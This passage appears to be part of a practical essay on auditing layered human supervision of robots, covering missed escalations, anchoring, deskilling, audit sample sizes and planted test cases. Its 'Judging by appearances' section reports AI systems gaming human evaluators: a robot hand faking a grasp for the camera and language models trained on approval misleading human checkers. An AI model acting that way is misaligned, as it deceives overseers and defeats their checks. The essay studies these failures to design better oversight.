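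Training a robot on its supervisors' answers makes missed escalations harder to find. Suppose a robot is uncertain whether a gripper holds a test tube securely, and a novice wrongly answers yes. If that answer goes into the training data, and other novices make the same mistake, the robot may become confident that such grasps are secure. It then stops requesting help with them, so no person sees the error, and the drop in requests looks like progress. A team that trains on answers should therefore record which answers trained each policy, so that when an audit finds a mistake, the team can correct that case and remove similar labels.

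### Experts who see the first answer

An expert who reviews a case may not give an independent opinion, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

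Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect might be smaller in robotics, if experts trust novices less than radiologists trust a program, but it could still ruin an audit. If novices get 6% of settled cases wrong and an auditor who sees their answers accepts half of the mistakes, the measured error rate is 3%. If the true rate then doubles to 12%, the measured rate rises to 6%, and a manager who expects 6% sees nothing unusual.

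In audits, the remedy is to hide the novice's answer until the expert has recorded their own. This is harder when an expert takes over a live robot, because the expert needs to know what the novice has already tried, such as pulling the gripper twice to the left, and can see the result anyway. The handover screen can still show what the novice did but reveal what the novice thinks is wrong only on request.

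### Experts who lose practice

An expert who receives only escalated cases stops seeing ordinary ones. This could weaken their skill at routine work and their sense of what normal looks like. There is evidence of such a loss in colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid. Before the aid was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without the aid.

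The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop. Its setting also differs from layered supervision, which takes easy cases away from experts instead of adding a helper to every case. But the drop occurred within months and among experienced doctors, which is reason enough to measure experts as well as novices.

Random audits should also keep experts in practice at judging ordinary cases. In the example, two experts share about 42 audited cases a day, so each spends roughly an hour on ordinary work. Judging recordings won't maintain the hand skills needed for teleoperation, so each expert could also take a few routine requests directly every week.

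### Judging by appearances

Some errors go unnoticed because the robot's behaviour looks right. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand trained by people who compared short videos and picked the better attempt at grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

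That was an early system, but the problem has since appeared in a stronger form in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, which rewarded them for being convincing, and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. On a set of reading questions, the training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks, it rose by 18 points.

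The closest evidence for robots is the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, in which few participants noticed the robot's one serious mistake in one of the tunnels. The robot wasn't trained on their responses, so the study doesn't show how a robot learns to exploit people's failure to notice errors.

An expert who audits from the same camera view may repeat the novice's mistake. If the camera shows the hand from the front, the expert may also see a grasp where there is none. Auditors therefore need evidence that the novice didn't have, such as a second camera, the force on the fingers, or video of the next ten seconds, which would show the object still on the table if the robot wasn't holding it. The cameras on Austin's buses were useful because they provided this kind of additional evidence.

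### Drift as the easy cases disappear

Novices can also become less accurate without any change in their skill. As a robot learns, it stops requesting help with easy cases, and the ones that remain are harder. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, after its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. An agent tested on the 2022 mix would have shown skill mostly at a kind of case that made up little of the work by 2026.

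Suppose novices handle 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones a day. They get 2% of the easy cases and 42% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 60 errors, or 6%. The robot then learns to handle 600 of the easy cases alone. The novices now handle 300 easy cases and 100 hard ones and make 48 errors, or 12%. Their error rate has doubled, even though they are just as accurate on each type of case and make fewer errors in total. When the error rate rises, supervisors should therefore check the mix of cases before retraining anybody, and perhaps move a type of case up to the experts.

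New software can also change which mistakes a robot makes. Waymo traced its school bus fault to a release of 20 August 2025 that altered how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. The feature that led them to move out of a bus's way was older and had not caused this problem before. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company decided to send out a correction on 30 October, 38 days after the first known event. It is therefore sensible to audit more cases in the first days after every new policy, when old error rates are least reliable.

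### Why audits must include settled cases

Experts can't find missed escalations by studying the escalated cases more closely, because the missed ones aren't among them. An expert who checked all 150 escalated cases twice would still find none of the 51 errors in the other 850.

Novices' provisional answers on escalated cases can't show how often novices are wrong on the cases they settle themselves. Novices might be wrong on 42% of the cases they escalate and 6% of those they settle, and the second figure could double while the first stayed the same. Weighting can't correct for this, because settled cases have no chance of entering the sample.

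The audit therefore has to draw on settled cases at random. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. After novices have recorded their answers, a program picks cases at random, so nobody can take extra care over the ones an expert will check.
2. The expert sees everything the novice saw, plus any later evidence, but not the novice's name or answer.
3. The expert records an answer, and only then sees the novice's.
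4. Where they differ on a case that could cause serious harm, a second expert decides, also without seeing the earlier answers.

Several companies already do part of this. Tesla told Markey that it audits randomly chosen help requests and that trained leads judge whether the operator took the right action. Waymo logs every interaction and samples some for quality checks, scoring its agents on correctness and handling time. Neither company's letter mentions hiding the first answer from the reviewer or gives an error rate.

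### How many cases to audit

The size of the sample depends on how small a change the manager needs to detect. Suppose the normal error rate is 6% and the manager wants to know if it has risen to 12%. Two kinds of mistake are possible. The audit can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, which the manager limits to 5%, or it can miss a real rise, which the manager limits to 20%. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.) The approximate number of cases is

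*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the normal rate, *p*₁ is the higher one, and 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve for 5% and 20%. With 0.06 and 0.12, the two terms in the first bracket are 0.391 and 0.273. Their sum squared is 0.44, and dividing by 0.06² gives about 122 cases. At 42 audits a day, that takes three days.

Three days produce 126 cases, with about 8 mistakes expected at the normal rate and 15 at the doubled one. The manager needs a cut-off between them. Because mistakes come in whole numbers, no cut-off gives exactly 5% and 80%:

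| Raise the alarm at | False alarms if the rate is still 6% | Chance of detecting 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mistakes | 8% | 84% |
| 13 mistakes | 4% | 76% |

If the team repeats the test every three days, a 4% false alarm rate means about five false alarms a year. The team should therefore respond to an alarm first with more audits rather than a shutdown, unless the mistakes found are dangerous.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The next table uses the same limits on both kinds of mistake.

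| Change to detect | Audited cases needed | Days at 42 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 12%, whole team | 122 | 3 |
| 1% to 2%, whole team | 792 | 19 |
| 6% to 12%, one novice out of eight | 122 of that novice's cases | 23 |

The last row takes so long because each novice accounts for only about five audits a day. Spotting the change in the team's overall error rate would take even longer. If one novice in eight doubles their error rate, the team's rate rises only from 6% to 6.75%, and detecting that takes about 6,400 audits, or five months.

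Random audits are also poor at finding one particular rare error. An audit of 5% of cases would probably have missed a single wrong answer about a school bus. Even if the same mistake occurred ten times, the audit would have only a 40% chance of selecting at least one of them. The manager can audit dangerous types of case at a higher rate, or audit all of them, and then weight the results so that these cases don't distort the overall estimate.

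### Planting cases with known answers

Another way to measure errors on rare types of request is to plant examples. A program inserts a recording with a known answer into the novice's queue and compares the novice's reply with that answer. This resembles a qualification test but takes place during ordinary work, when the novice may be tired or in a hurry. If only one request a day concerns a stopped school bus, auditing a random 5% of requests will check one about every three weeks. Planting one example per novice per day gives eight checks daily across the team and takes 24 minutes of novice time, which costs $6.

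Planted cases also counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A novice who has confirmed 200 secure grasps in a row may likewise miss that the next one is slipping. Airport security services use planted cases for this reason, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

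The same method can test the expert auditors. Suppose a manager plants settled cases that contain known mistakes, and the expert finds 80% of the mistakes. If the expert's audits of real cases show an error rate of 4.8%, the true rate is probably closer to 6% (4.8 ÷ 0.8).

The recordings have to look real. Waymo already uses playback of recorded events to train its agents, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations, so companies have suitable material. Questions about images are easy to plant, because the novice gives an answer and moves on. Teleoperation tests are much harder to plant, because a recorded robot doesn't respond to the controls and the novice will notice at once. They need a good simulator, or an expert who puts a real robot in a difficult position without telling the novice. The novice's response to a planted test must never reach a working robot, and the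 team has to replace recordings before people learn to recognise them.

### Comparing escalation rates between people

Escalation rates take no extra work to collect, and a separate rate for each person can show where to look for errors. In the example, each of the eight novices handles about 125 requests a day, or 625 in five days. If everyone escalates 15% of them, each novice should escalate about 94, and chance will rarely move that figure outside the range from 76 to 111. A novice who escalated only 50 is doing something different from the others.

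A novice with a low escalation rate may be unusually skilled, or may be settling cases that need an expert. Auditing an extra 20 of that novice's settled cases a day, on top of the usual five, would reach the required 122 in about five days instead of 23, and would take one more hour of expert time daily. Comparing novices' escalation rates is fair only if they all draw from the same mix of requests, as they do when software assigns requests from a common pool. The comparison should also cover the same week for everyone, because the whole team's rate rises as the robot learns. Paying novices to keep their rates low would make a low rate useless as a warning.

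How a company treats mistakes also affects how many it hears about. Waymo told Markey that it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining before the agent returns to live work. This keeps someone who has just made a serious error away from the next car. It could also discourage an agent who realises a minute later that an answer was wrong from reporting it, even though that report would be the fastest warning available. Interiano describes a different emphasis at Aurora, where staff can report safety concerns without fear of retaliation and the company investigates whether its software or procedures contributed to an error. A team could combine the two by pausing a novice's work on that type of case after any serious mistake, but being more lenient when the novice reports the mistake than when an audit finds it.
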